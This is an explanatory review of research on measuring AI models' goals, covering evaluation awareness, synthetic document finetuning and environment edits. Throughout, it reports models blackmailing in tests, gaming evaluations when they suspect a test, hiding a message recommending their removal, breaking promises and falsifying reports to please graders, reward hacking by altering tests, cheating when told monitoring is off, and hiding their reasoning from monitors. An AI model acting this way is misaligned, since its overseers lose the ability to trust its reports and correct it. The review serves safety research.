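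Claude Opus 4 dates from 2025, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in its blackmail tests. The reaction also varies between models. When Sutradhar and Roger told their trained Qwen model that the same scenario was a real deployment, its blackmail rate didn't clearly change.

In other cases, a model has written down how it worked out the right answer to a test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, examined whether models do what users and developers want or what earns reward from their grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training or testing. The obvious method is to state in the prompt that users prefer one thing and the grader another, and see which the model chooses.

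Højmark and colleagues show three transcripts in which this went wrong. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Another decided that the stated grader preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. The third, GPT-5.5, also treated the choice as a test and wrote its code in the style that users supposedly preferred.

The first of these transcripts is the most damaging for the method. The model was trying to please a grader, so it gave the answer that would identify it as loyal to users. Anyone scoring its choices would conclude the opposite of the truth about its goal. Højmark and colleagues chose these transcripts as illustrations, so the examples don't indicate how common such reasoning is. But the risk was one of their two reasons for not stating preferences in the prompt in their main experiments; the other was that models might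 not believe the statements.

The same thing could happen with the backup. An agent that wants to look good to a grader may work out that a sensible agent would stop once told that a backup exists. It would then stop to impress the grader, and the tester would wrongly conclude that its goal was the backup.

The main evidence that suspicion doesn't distort the result comes from a task in which Kimi K2.5 had to improve a funding email for investors. Aditya and Gerson found that Kimi warned investors, refused the task or quietly complied at almost the same rates whether or not it wrote that the situation might be a test. In one run, it reasoned that even in a test, the right response would be to hold back the email and escalate. They infer that Kimi had simulation awareness but was not gaming the test.

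The similar rates are reassuring, but that label doesn't fit every run. In one quoted passage, Kimi described the situation as a test of "ethical decision-making in AI", which is a reasonable guess at what was being measured. It may have guessed correctly and done what it would have done anyway. Kimi also mentioned a test in under 10 per cent of runs, so the comparison rests on relatively few aware runs.

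Kimi K2.5 doesn't always behave this way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a research review, cites work by Aranguri and Bloom in which verbalised awareness of being tested caused the model to refuse more requests on FORTRESS, a safety benchmark. It also cites experiments by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted statements of awareness into the reasoning of several openly available models and found little effect on their answers. A tester therefore can't assume that a model's reaction to one test will carry over to another.

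### A false effect of sixteen points

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an assistant hides a message recommending its removal in order to stay in use. She runs the scenario 100 times unchanged, then another 100 times with an added sentence stating that the board has already decided to keep the assistant.

In this invented case, the assistant doesn't care whether it stays, so believing the added sentence doesn't change what it does. But it hides the message in only 10 per cent of runs when it suspects a test, and in 50 per cent when it doesn't. The added sentence sounds a little too convenient, which raises the share of runs in which the assistant suspects a test from 20 to 60 per cent.

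| Version | Aware runs in which it hides the message | Unaware runs in which it hides the message | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | 2 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 42 |
| Told that its place is secure | 6 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 26 |

The rate falls from 42 to 26 per cent. The tester sees the assistant misbehave less once its place is secure, which is just what she would expect if it had been protecting itself. The whole fall comes from suspicion:

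false effect = (change in share of aware runs) × (rate when aware − rate when unaware)

= (0.60 − 0.20) × (0.10 − 0.50) = −0.16

The false effect is large because both differences are large. The change in awareness is larger than any Järviniemi and colleagues found for a single feature. If the sentence only doubled the odds of awareness, from 20 to 33 per cent of runs, the false effect would be about 5 points. If the assistant behaved the same way in aware and unaware runs, as Kimi did with the funding email, there would be no false effect.

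Suspicion can also hide a real effect. An agent that cares about having a backup and believes one exists may still make a second to be safe if it suspects a test of its diligence. The tester would then see no drop in effort and conclude that the agent had some other goal.

### Discarding the aware runs

One remedy is to remove every run in which the model mentions a test, as Aditya and Gerson did in their analysis of the funding email. In the invented case, this would work if the assistant always mentioned its suspicions. The tester would compare 40 of 80 runs with 20 of 40, find a rate of 50 per cent in both, and correctly conclude that the claim had no effect.

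Comparing only the unaware runs works if those runs are otherwise alike in the two versions. They may not be, because the added sentence affects which runs remain. Suppose the assistant starts out reasoning carefully in 40 of every 100 runs and hastily in the other 60. When it doesn't suspect a test, it hides the message in 20 per cent of careful runs and 60 per cent of hasty ones, whatever the tester tells it about its future. Without the added sentence, the assistant suspects a test in 20 of the careful runs. With the sentence, it suspects one in all 40 careful runs and 20 of the hasty ones.

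| Version | Careful runs left | Hasty runs left | Runs left in which it hides the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | 20 | 60 | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Told that its place is secure | 0 | 40 | 24 of 40 (60%) |

After the tester discards the runs in which the assistant suspected a test, the assistant misbehaves more in the remaining runs when its place is secure, even though the claim still has no effect. A drug trial has the same problem if the drug's side effects make the frailest patients in one group drop out and the researchers count only those who finish the course. The remaining groups are no longer comparable, even if the researchers assigned patients at random.

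The tester can also discard suspicious runs only when the model mentions its suspicion. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's tests of two Claude models. When testers asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 per cent of the time. Yet the rate at which the models raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. A tester who read only the reasoning would have thought that the newer model was less aware. But the question itself may make a model think of a test, so the answers don't establish how often it was suspicious during the task.

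Developers have also begun to look for awareness of being tested in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card (the developer's report on a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often turns in Anthropic's behavioural tests showed signs of it. Only the internal readings indicated awareness in 6.5 per cent of turns, only the text did in 0.8 per cent, and both did in 0.3 per cent. Another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. If the readings are right, discarding runs on the basis of the text would miss about six in seven of the turns with clear signs of awareness.

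Awareness of being tested has remained common in later models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned evaluations significantly more often than earlier models. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5 described awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no measured awareness to near the level of American models within a few months.

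The newest figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the system card gives almost no indication of how, or how much, the awareness changed those choices. The size of the change matters more for a goal probe, because the false effect depends on how differently the model behaves in aware and unaware runs, as well as on how many runs are aware.

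Training may be making models' awareness of being tested less visible. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview from June 2026, attributes this partly to an accident in which Anthropic's training of two models rewarded or penalised their written reasoning. This may have taught them to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor. In a test of whether OpenAI's o3 would falsify records, the share of runs in which it reasoned about graders and oversight fell from 54.9 per cent late in one stage of training to 2.7 per cent in the released model. Its misbehaviour also almost disappeared, but OpenAI is unsure whether the model became more honest or stopped writing such thoughts down.

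Much of the false effect remains when the assistant suspects a test without saying so. If the assistant in the first invented case mentions only half of its suspicions, discarding the runs in which it mentions them leaves 90 runs without the added sentence and 70 with it. It hides the message in 41 of the 90 (about 46 per cent) and 23 of the 70 (about 33 per cent), so the false effect shrinks only from 16 percentage points to 13.

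Internal readings aren't yet reliable enough to solve this. Donnelly and colleagues trained an openly available model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was in an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. This let them identify the runs in which the model held that belief. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity using three kinds of tool, including simple classifiers and the Jacobian lens that Sutradhar and Roger used to look for disbelief, but none did so reliably.

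The model added the symbol to 99.7 per cent of answers on a standard multiple-choice exam, but to only 0.2 per cent in Anthropic's blackmail and espionage scenarios, and 0.4 per cent even when the prompt in those scenarios stated that the interaction was an evaluation. So the symbol probably misses much of the model's awareness of being tested in agentic settings, and the experiment doesn't establish how well the tools would work there.

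A tester can instead keep all the runs and measure awareness separately in each version, as Järviniemi and colleagues did. If awareness is about the same in both, suspicion is less likely to explain the result, though awareness that the agent doesn't express could still differ. She could also announce the test in both versions, which should bring awareness close to 100 per cent in each. But then she would learn only how the agent behaves when it knows about the test, and Fable 5.2 behaved very differently on the honeypot when it knew than when it didn't.

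## Changing a belief by training instead of by telling

A tester can also train the model to believe the claim beforehand instead of stating it in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this in July 2026 with synthetic document finetuning (SDF) to find out whether models act to please their graders. They chose training because a model might disbelieve or try to game a claim stated in its prompt.

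The study measured reward-seeking, which is how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Graders usually reward what developers intend, so a model that tries to follow its developers' intentions behaves just like one that tries to satisfy its grader. The two behave differently only if they believe the grader rewards something other than what the developers intend.

This goal probe changes which action seems to lead to the outcome, without making any outcome certain. The equivalent for Alice would be convincing her that watering stunts her plants. If she then stopped, she had been watering them to make them grow.

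### Why one belief was not enough

Højmark and colleagues set three requirements for the change in belief. It must be precise, altering only what the model believes about the grader. The model must internalise it, which means acting on the belief and not just repeating it when asked. The change must also be contrastive, with the grader wanting one thing and somebody else the opposite.

They added the third requirement after a simpler version failed. They had trained several models, each to please a particular authority, such as the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and then gave each model a belief about what one authority preferred. One model that aimed to please the leadership learned of a fictional EU law favouring list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. The model started writing comprehensions because, according to its reasoning, the leadership would want to comply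 with EU law. Behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the test couldn't show which authority a model was trying to please.

Højmark and colleagues use the term "belief transfer" for when a model learns what one authority wants and infers that another wants it too. The inference may be sensible, since a model that cares only about users could suppose that graders reward comprehensions because users like them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, also mentions the possibility that reading thousands of documents about comprehensions simply makes them more likely to come to mind.

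The solution was to train two copies of each model on opposite beliefs.

| | Grader prefers | Users prefer |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | Comprehensions | For-loops |
| Second copy | For-loops | Comprehensions |

If the model follows the grader, the first copy will write more comprehensions than the second. If it serves users, the second will write more. Neither copy can assume that the grader and the users agree, and both copies' training data describes both styles.

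This rules out belief transfer only between the two authorities in the documents. A model loyal to OpenAI's leadership might still side with the grader against users if it assumes the leadership approves of its own grader. Højmark and colleagues therefore also tested the grader against the leadership, along with every other pairing of the grader, users, the leadership and EU law, which served as a control.

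They also tested two other style choices, single or double quotation marks and two ways of handling errors. None of the choices affects whether the code is correct. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half for each authority. The documents described what the authorities preferred but never showed a model complying, because the copies might then have imitated that model regardless of their goals.

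### The log-odds gap

The simplest measure is the difference between how often the two copies use a style. But if a model already writes comprehensions 95 per cent of the time, a belief in their favour can add at most 5 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues therefore compare odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Write f for a style, ¬f for its opposite, G for the grader and D for the other authority. R is the rate at which a copy uses f, given what it believes each authority prefers. The gap is:

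Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − logit R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)), the natural logarithm of the odds. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Suppose the first copy writes comprehensions in 80 per cent of its answers and the second in 20 per cent. Their odds are 4 and 0.25, and the gap is the difference between the natural logs of these odds, 1.39 − (−1.39) = 2.77. For a style that is common anyway, the rates might be 98 and 80 per cent. These differ by 18 percentage points rather than 60, but the odds are 49 and 4, so the gap is 3.89 − 1.39 = 2.51, nearly as large. To avoid infinite log odds when a copy always or never uses a style, Højmark and colleagues in effect add one imaginary answer of each kind before calculating the rate.

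### Models with known goals

Nobody knows how strongly an ordinary model pursues its grader's approval, so Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to have specific goals. They put gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, in situations where satisfying the users, the grader and the leadership required different actions, and told it whom to serve. They kept the runs in which it obeyed and rewrote its reasoning to present serving that authority as its own goal. They then trained a separate model for each authority on the rewritten runs.

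On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three models. The model trained to please the grader, for example, had a gap of 81 percentage points in favour of the grader over users. On three other kinds of coding task, the method was right about the models trained to please the grader and the leadership, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader before this training, and that the users' model learned its new goal least well. Training still moved its gap towards users on all four kinds of task. The method therefore seems better at comparing two versions of a model than at identifying a single model's goal.

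SDF also weakened the goals it was supposed to reveal. In a separate test, the three models did what their chosen authority wanted in 67 to 72 per cent of cases before SDF and in 37 to 46 per cent afterwards. They still favoured that authority about three to one over each of the others, but an intervention that changed only beliefs about preferences would not have lowered these rates.

Two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided a more independent check. Redwood had trained them on programming problems until they learned to reward-hack by altering the tests that judged their code. On comprehensions, gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it, while Kimi K2.5's rose only from 2 to 15. This matches Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had taken to reward hacking more strongly. The SDF documents never mentioned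 altering tests, so the method probably detected a general interest in pleasing the grader and not just a habit of cheating.

### Results for o3

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are versions of the model saved at different points in training. This training run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint to cover every style, pair of authorities and direction.

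On average across 14 kinds of coding task, the late checkpoint sided with the grader more than the early one did, whichever authority was on the other side. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the late checkpoint had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described. The trend varied by task, and on tasks that combined programming with an ethical dilemma, the grader's advantage over users probably did not grow.

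They also tested honesty. An agent needed a restricted editing tool to finish a programming task, but to get access it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent broke its promise, with the gaps converted to log-odds.

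| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards task completion | Believes grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what the model believed the grader would reward. The same pattern appeared in a task where the agent could avoid trouble by falsifying a regulatory report.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before SDF. Learning that the grader rewards task completion therefore changed its behaviour little, but learning that the grader rewards honesty changed it a great deal. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after SDF with either belief. Højmark and colleagues suspect that documents about honesty made promise-keeping more prominent in general. A tester who trained only the task-completion copy of the early checkpoint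 and compared it with the original could have wrongly concluded that believing the grader rewards task completion makes a model more honest. Comparing the two trained copies avoids this mistake as long as the side effect is about equally strong in both.

### What the models remembered

Comparing opposite beliefs works best if the model recalls both. But when the o3 checkpoints mentioned the trained-in preferences during coding tasks, they almost always mentioned only the grader's. In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks but not that the leadership liked double ones. A model that recalls only the grader's preference could assume that everyone else shares it, which makes belief transfer possible again.

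Models may use beliefs that they don't mention, though, and selective memory could be a sign of what a model cares about. The model trained to please OpenAI's leadership correctly said which style EU law preferred only 27 per cent of the time, but it was always right when Højmark and colleagues trained it on the EU documents alone. They also found that, after training on both beliefs, the model recalled both preferences in 18 per cent of its answers and then gave the leadership's anyway.

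The late o3 checkpoint mentioned the trained-in preferences more often than the early one, which could explain some of its larger gap. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the runs in which the model recalled the preferences correctly, and the average gap still grew. But on ten of the 14 kinds of task, this filter kept at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's runs. The remaining runs may also differ between checkpoints in other ways, a problem that also arises when researchers discard runs in which a model suspects a test.

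A common problem with SDF is that the model can state a belief but doesn't use it. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, describe several remedies. They left out the special label and the ordinary web pages that Slocum and colleagues had used to stop models from bringing up a planted claim at random. They also wrote documents about situations closer to the test. However, Slocum and colleagues had found that leaving out the web pages makes planted claims easier to recognise as false.

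### The same test in the prompt

Højmark and colleagues also ran their experiment by stating the opposite preferences in the prompt. They added an instruction to consider these preferences because the models otherwise often ignored them. This version worked on models that they had explicitly instructed to serve one authority. It also showed both o3 checkpoints siding with the grader.

But it did not show the increase during training. The early checkpoint had the larger gaps when the preferences were in the system prompt, and the results were mixed when they were in the user's message. Five other prompt-based tests were also inconclusive, with two higher for the early checkpoint, two for the late one and one tie. GPT-5.5 was especially sensitive to wording. Adding a short label that encouraged it to think about the purpose of the task changed its gaps in the grader's favour from 19 and 40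 points to −9 and −5.

Højmark and colleagues conclude that telling can detect reward-seeking but can't measure how much there is. They attribute this limit to the late checkpoint's greater tendency to reason about what a test is for. They acknowledge that the checkpoint had also become worse at following instructions in general, which would weaken its response to anything in a prompt.

Nobody has an independent measure of how reward-seeking the two checkpoints are. There is a decent case for believing the SDF result, since it fits what Højmark and colleagues expected this kind of training to do, and the method did fairly well on models with known goals. But the experiment's evidence that telling and training can give different answers is stronger than its evidence that training gives the right one.

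### Side effects and suspicion

Højmark and colleagues matched the length, number and structure of the two sets of documents, but the sets might still differ in more than the preferences they describe. One might be more believable or more flattering to its authority. They argue that such a difference couldn't explain why the gap grew between checkpoints, since every checkpoint trained on the same documents. That is mostly right, although a later checkpoint might react differently to the same flaw. When they asked the early and late checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents were, the scores fell slightly for all four authorities, so there was no sign of a growing bias towards the grader.

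Training also changes a model in ways that a sentence in the prompt doesn't. According to Højmark and Scheurer, after SDF gpt-oss-120b failed to end its answers properly and trailed off into nonsense in roughly 2 to 10 per cent of cases. Some of their trained models also did worse on general tests of ability. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained by ordinary SDF became worse at telling real things from invented ones.

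The models showed little sign of doubting the trained-in beliefs. Højmark and colleagues used other models to search about 80,000 runs for such doubts, and checked the most suspicious cases by hand. They found one run in which a model wondered whether the information might be a "red herring". The search could only find doubts that a model wrote down.

On LessWrong, a reader of the work by Højmark and colleagues asked whether the method works only because models haven't yet learned to distrust their training data. One of the researchers replied that training on fake documents might well stop working on more capable models, and that developers could probably train even current ones to notice false facts. Another reader pointed out that the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, which might have made them side with OpenAI's leadership more often. But the same reader noted that gpt-oss-120b has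 safety training and still leans towards the grader.

A small gap is hard to interpret because the researchers had to adjust the training recipe many times before it worked reliably. On a new model, a gap near zero could mean either that the grader doesn't influence the model's behavior or that the training didn't properly instill the belief.

### Making a message believable

Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, combine training with telling. They studied models that pursue a hidden goal only when they think nobody is watching. Such a model may suspect a trap if it reads in a prompt that monitoring is off. So Haroen and colleagues trained models on documents that made such a message credible, for example by describing a technical fault that disables monitoring, and then put the message in the prompt.

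None of the 13 open models tested reliably hid a goal in this way without being told to, so the researchers mostly instructed models to do it. In one test, Kimi K2.6 played a sales assistant whose customers asked about drawbacks. When a memo said that monitoring was off, the model withheld the drawbacks in 11 per cent of runs before SDF and 90 per cent afterwards. When monitoring was on, the rate changed little. In another experiment, messages that the documents didn't support had only a small effect, which suggests that the training taught a specific belief rather than a general willingness to misbehave.

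A programming experiment gives enough detail to separate belief from its effects. DeepSeek V3.1 was given tests that it could pass only by cheating. The figures are for runs in which a message said that monitoring was off.

| | Before SDF | After SDF |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model believed the message | 48% | 84% |
| Cheating when it believed the message | 33% | 67% |
| Cheating when it doubted the message | 0% | 0% |
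| Cheating overall | 16% | 58% |

If SDF had only made the model believe the message more often, cheating would have risen to about 0.84 × 33 = 28 per cent. The rest of the increase came from more frequent cheating in runs where the model believed the message. The model may have believed it more firmly, or the training may have made the model more willing to cheat. The model never cheated with monitoring on, either before or after the training, which favours the first explanation. In a similar experiment on Kimi, however, cheating under active monitoring rose from 3 to 32 per cent, so that training changed more than whether the model believed the message.

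*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports a case in which telling worked better than training. Models that learn to reward-hack can start to misbehave more widely, perhaps because they associate reward hacking with being a bad model. Jose and Stastny first trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models then spoke of it favourably, but they still misbehaved widely after learning to do it. The wider misbehaviour was prevented when the prompt described reward hacking as acceptable while the models were learning it. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add new associations predictably but struggles to override existing ones.

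### Training in "the backup already exists"

Højmark and colleagues' method doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid modification. One way to tell them apart would be to convince the model that nobody will ever modify it again and see whether it still tries to please the grader. That would be a goal probe of the original kind, in which the model believes an outcome is already secured.

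A belief that there is a backup in the folder tonight is harder to train in than a belief about a grader's preferences, because it concerns only one run, while the grader's preferences are the same in every task. The tester could instead train in a general belief that implies it, such as that a scheduled job at this company always leaves a valid backup. Jose and Stastny's findings suggest this should be fairly easy to add, since the agent has no prior beliefs about the company to override. The agent would also have to recall it during the task without being asked.

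Belief transfer could then return in another form, because an agent that believes in the scheduled job may infer that the company doesn't want extra backups. The tester could deal with this by setting two possible goals against each other, as Højmark and colleagues did with two authorities. One copy would learn that the backup is certain to happen but that reviewers still expect a report of an export. The other would learn that there is no scheduled job but that reviewers automatically approve every report.

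| What the agent wants | Backup certain, approval not | Approval certain, backup not |
|---|---|---|
| A backup | Does not export | Exports |
| The reviewers' approval | Exports | Does not export |

Both copies' training text would mention backups and reviewers equally often, and the tester would compare how often each copy exports. She would still have to check that both copies adopted both beliefs, and that neither inferred from them that the company's wishes had changed.

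Haroen and colleagues' approach would suit a belief about a single run better. The tester could train one model on documents about a monitoring system whose green light always means that a valid backup exists, then show it a green light in some runs and a red light in others. This would avoid comparing two separately trained models, but the agent might still suspect the light because it appears in the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger's method of training a model to believe the contents of a marked part of its prompt would also let the tester change the belief from run to run. But it worked less well than ordinary SDF for events after the model's training cutoff, such as tonight's backup.

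None of these methods puts a backup in the folder, so an agent that looks will still find nothing there and may make one. To prevent this, the tester would also have to supply the file. Training a belief into the agent is more promising for outcomes it can't inspect, such as a board's decision to keep it in use.

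## Changing the environment an agent works in

A tester who puts a valid backup in the folder doesn't have to worry about the agent checking for it. But the agent still learns about the file only by reading text, so it isn't obvious how this differs from saying in the prompt that the backup exists.

### What makes a change environmental

*LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (2025) describes the state of an agent as a pair (h, e), where h is the conversation history and e is the environment. The model sees only h, and chooses an action a from it. Software runs that action on e, which produces an observation o and possibly a changed environment e′:

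(e′, o) = a(e)

The software then adds the action and the observation to h, and the model chooses again. In practice, e consists of files and running processes on the local machine and the state of outside network services, according to *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing agent state.

Telling a language model that its goal is achieved changes h but not the environment e. Intervening on the environment changes e, and h changes only if the agent does something that reveals the difference.

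A tester could blur this distinction by faking a tool result. Suppose the agent lists the folder and she adds a line for a backup that isn't there. The text appears where real information about the environment would, but it covers only one request. If the agent then tries to restore the database from that file, the software runs the command on the environment e, and the command fails. To maintain the deception, she would need a matching result for every command the agent might run. She would then have built a simulated folder containing a backup, which would work as well as a real one for this purpose. A change therefore counts as environmental only if the results of all the agent's actions change together, as they would if the outcome held, whether or not a physical disk is involved.

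Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, changed h without changing e. They had Qwen3-14B, a small open model, do household tasks in a text game. At one point they replaced what the agent saw with what it had seen two actions earlier, leaving the game unchanged. They then continued each run in two copies and gave one an extra "look" command, which returned the true current state. The extra look turned some failures into successes and some successes into failures. Further tests showed that the new information could not explain all of the benefit, so even a true observation can have side effects.

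Their way of pairing runs would suit a goal probe. A tester could copy the sandbox and the conversation just before the agent exports the database, and add a backup to only one copy. The two runs would be identical up to that point, though copying a sandbox doesn't copy outside services the agent uses.

### Four ways to present an outcome

| Route | Example | What the agent finds if it looks |
|---|---|---|
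| Claim in the system prompt | The operator's instructions mention a valid backup | No backup |
| Claim by a user | The user mentions a valid backup | No backup |
| Claim in a file or tool result | A log records a successful backup | The log, but no backup |
| State the agent can check and act on | The backup itself | A backup that it can open and restore |

The rows are ordered from least to most support in the environment, not by how much a model trusts each source. A model may well trust an operator's sentence more than a log file. *AgentPerturb* (2026) similarly divides what an agent knows among four sources, including the user's message and the tool descriptions, and alters one while keeping the other three fixed. A tester could similarly present the backup claim through each of the first three routes to find out how much its source matters.

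One run in the UK AI Security Institute's *Propensity Inference* shows the difference between the last two rows. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing a security analyst, read an alert that a copy of itself had tried to smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a model. It dismissed the alert, as Järviniemi and colleagues had expected some models to do. Then it searched the sandbox for the weights, first by name and then by looking for any file over a gigabyte. It found nothing, because the alert was a real file but the weights existed only in the alert's text. Järviniemi and colleagues picked this run because it was surprising, and such behaviour was rare. But any tester could run into the same problem if the scenario's documents describe files that aren't on the disk.

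Making a real backup, rather than only telling the agent that one exists, changes three things. The agent can verify the claim by opening the file and restoring from it. Later observations, such as the amount of disk space in use, will agree with the claim. And exporting the database again will add little protection, whereas without a real backup the export would create the only one.

### Whether an action would work

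*Propensity Inference* measured what makes models act against people's wishes, across 11 scenarios, 23 models and 628,653 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues called six of the 12 features they studied strategic, because a model pursuing goals of its own would have a reason to respond to them. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant material.

They estimated the effect of each feature with a logistic regression:

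log-odds of acting against people's wishes = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here b is a baseline for the model and scenario, F₁ to F₁₂ are the values of the features, and each c is what the corresponding value contributes.

Strategic features accounted for slightly over half of what the 12 features could explain, and for 30 to 70 per cent in most models. This share did not clearly rise or fall with model capability. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, making that goal conflict with the company's, telling the model not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act.

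More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflicts, but much of this difference came from one scenario, in which a user wanted the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Models often asked the user to confirm first, which counted as misbehaviour. When Järviniemi and colleagues left out the four scenarios they considered most ambiguous, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models.

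Action efficacy, or whether the action would work, is the feature closest to a goal probe. According to the study's appendix, the researchers made the action ineffective in different ways:

- In one scenario, the user's calendar showed a meeting later that day with the person who was due to receive the email, so not sending it would not keep the information from them.
- Another included a notice that people would review emails to outside addresses before they went out, which might delay them by hours or even a day.
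- In a third, somebody else was independently reviewing the same records for cheating, so a model that covered up the cheating would probably fail.

Efficacy had only a small effect, and not consistently in the expected direction. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that consequences did not strongly drive the models' misbehaviour, compared with features that stood out more in the story. They caution that they don't know whether the models believed what they were meant to about efficacy, and that the efficacy edits were often subtler than those for threats and goal conflicts.

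One of their transcripts shows why the first caveat matters. Claude Opus 4, sorting messages for a chief executive, dismissed one that asked him to cancel the wider use of the assistant, reasoning that a direct message would reach him anyway. But according to the system prompt, dismissed messages were hidden and he rarely looked through them. Järviniemi and colleagues say such justifications were "not particularly rare", and they can't tell whether the model was confused, was giving a false reason, or was trying to mislead anyone reading its reasoning. If it was confused, the run was in the "effective" group even though the model believed its action had no effect. Enough runs like that would make it look as if models didn't care about efficacy even if they did, just as partial acceptance dilutes the effect of telling a model its goal is achieved.

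The wording, by contrast, should make efficacy look more important than it is. The notice about reviewing emails and the independent reviewer both imply that people are checking, so a model might behave better because somebody could catch it, not because its action would be pointless. The regression included human oversight as a separate feature, but it can't separate the effects of two ideas expressed in the same sentence. The small estimate is therefore slightly stronger evidence than it first appears that efficacy matters little.

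Järviniemi and colleagues also checked whether efficacy mattered more when the model had a stated goal, as it should if the model was working towards that goal. They found no significant difference, but they consider such combined effects hard to measure.

The paper calls all 12 features "environmental", but most reached the model as claims or instructions. Details varied between scenarios, so this table is based on the paper's examples.

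| How the feature typically reached the model | Features |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Stated goal; who can read its reasoning; instructions on misbehaviour, independence and how to reason; the label for its reasoning |
| Request from a user | Human oversight of its actions |
| Messages, documents and notices | Goal conflict; threat to the model; action efficacy; date |
| Material it has to work through | Amount of irrelevant content |

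Only the last row changes the task, for example by giving the model 16 emails to sort instead of 8, and nobody would expect a model to have a goal about the number of emails. The meeting in the calendar was never going to happen. The model could read about it but could not check that the information would get through. The efficacy result is therefore evidence of how models respond to written claims about consequences, but only weak evidence of what they do when the consequences themselves change.

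### Rewriting a file

In Aditya and Gerson's funding-email experiment, Kimi K2.5 learned from a file it found while working that the company was surveilling an ethnic minority. It warned investors, but not when the file contained only mundane material. This comparison shows that something in the file caused the warnings, but it removes every possible reason for them at once, so it can't show which ones mattered. Narrower edits separated the effect into parts.

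| Change | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Removed the ethical problem | 35% |
| Removed a sentence from the task about an automated workflow | 51% |
| Said that investors faced no financial risk | 54% |
| Added an assessment that the operations were lawful | 56% |
| Removed several reasons together | about 3% |

The edit in the second row, which replaced surveillance of people with surveillance of vehicles, had the largest effect of any single edit. To check that it had changed what they intended, Aditya and Gerson had Kimi justify its changes to the email. After the edit, Kimi no longer mentioned human rights, and the share of its justifications that gave ethical reasons fell from 84 to 26 per cent.

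Those justifications could not have replaced the experiment, though. With the original file, Kimi mentioned protecting investors in 100 per cent of its warnings and the law in 97 per cent, both more often than ethics. Yet removing either one had much less effect than removing ethics.

Wording still matters when the intervention is an edit to a file. In a related scenario, the company's technology helped a government move people off their land. A general statement that the operations were lawful cut warnings from 62 to 33 per cent, but an assessment citing particular laws cut them only to 46 per cent. If Kimi had been responding only to whether the operations were legal, the detailed version should have reduced warnings at least as much. Aditya and Gerson could not explain the difference.

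The company was fictional, so although Kimi could reread the real file and find the same words, it could not check whether anyone was under surveillance. Editing the file was therefore another way of telling Kimi about the victims and investors. It would have been a full environment intervention only if Kimi's goal had been about the file's contents. Unlike a line in the prompt, the edited text is something the agent finds during its own work, so it may look less like a hint from the user.

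*Model Incrimination* applies the same approach to six agentic environments. The researchers read models' written reasoning for possible motives, then changed the environment to test them. In one case, they tried to establish that Kimi K2 Thinking did not believe it was defying its user when it took shortcuts, but they remained unsure because other explanations were possible.

### When the work is already done

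Bug reports often stay open after the bug has been fixed, which gives researchers a natural version of the visible backup. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 real bug reports along with code that already contained the correct fix. The agents could run the code to confirm this, and the fix was the latest entry in the project's history. The five models still made unnecessary changes to the code in 35 to 65 per cent of cases, not counting edits to comments, documentation and tests.

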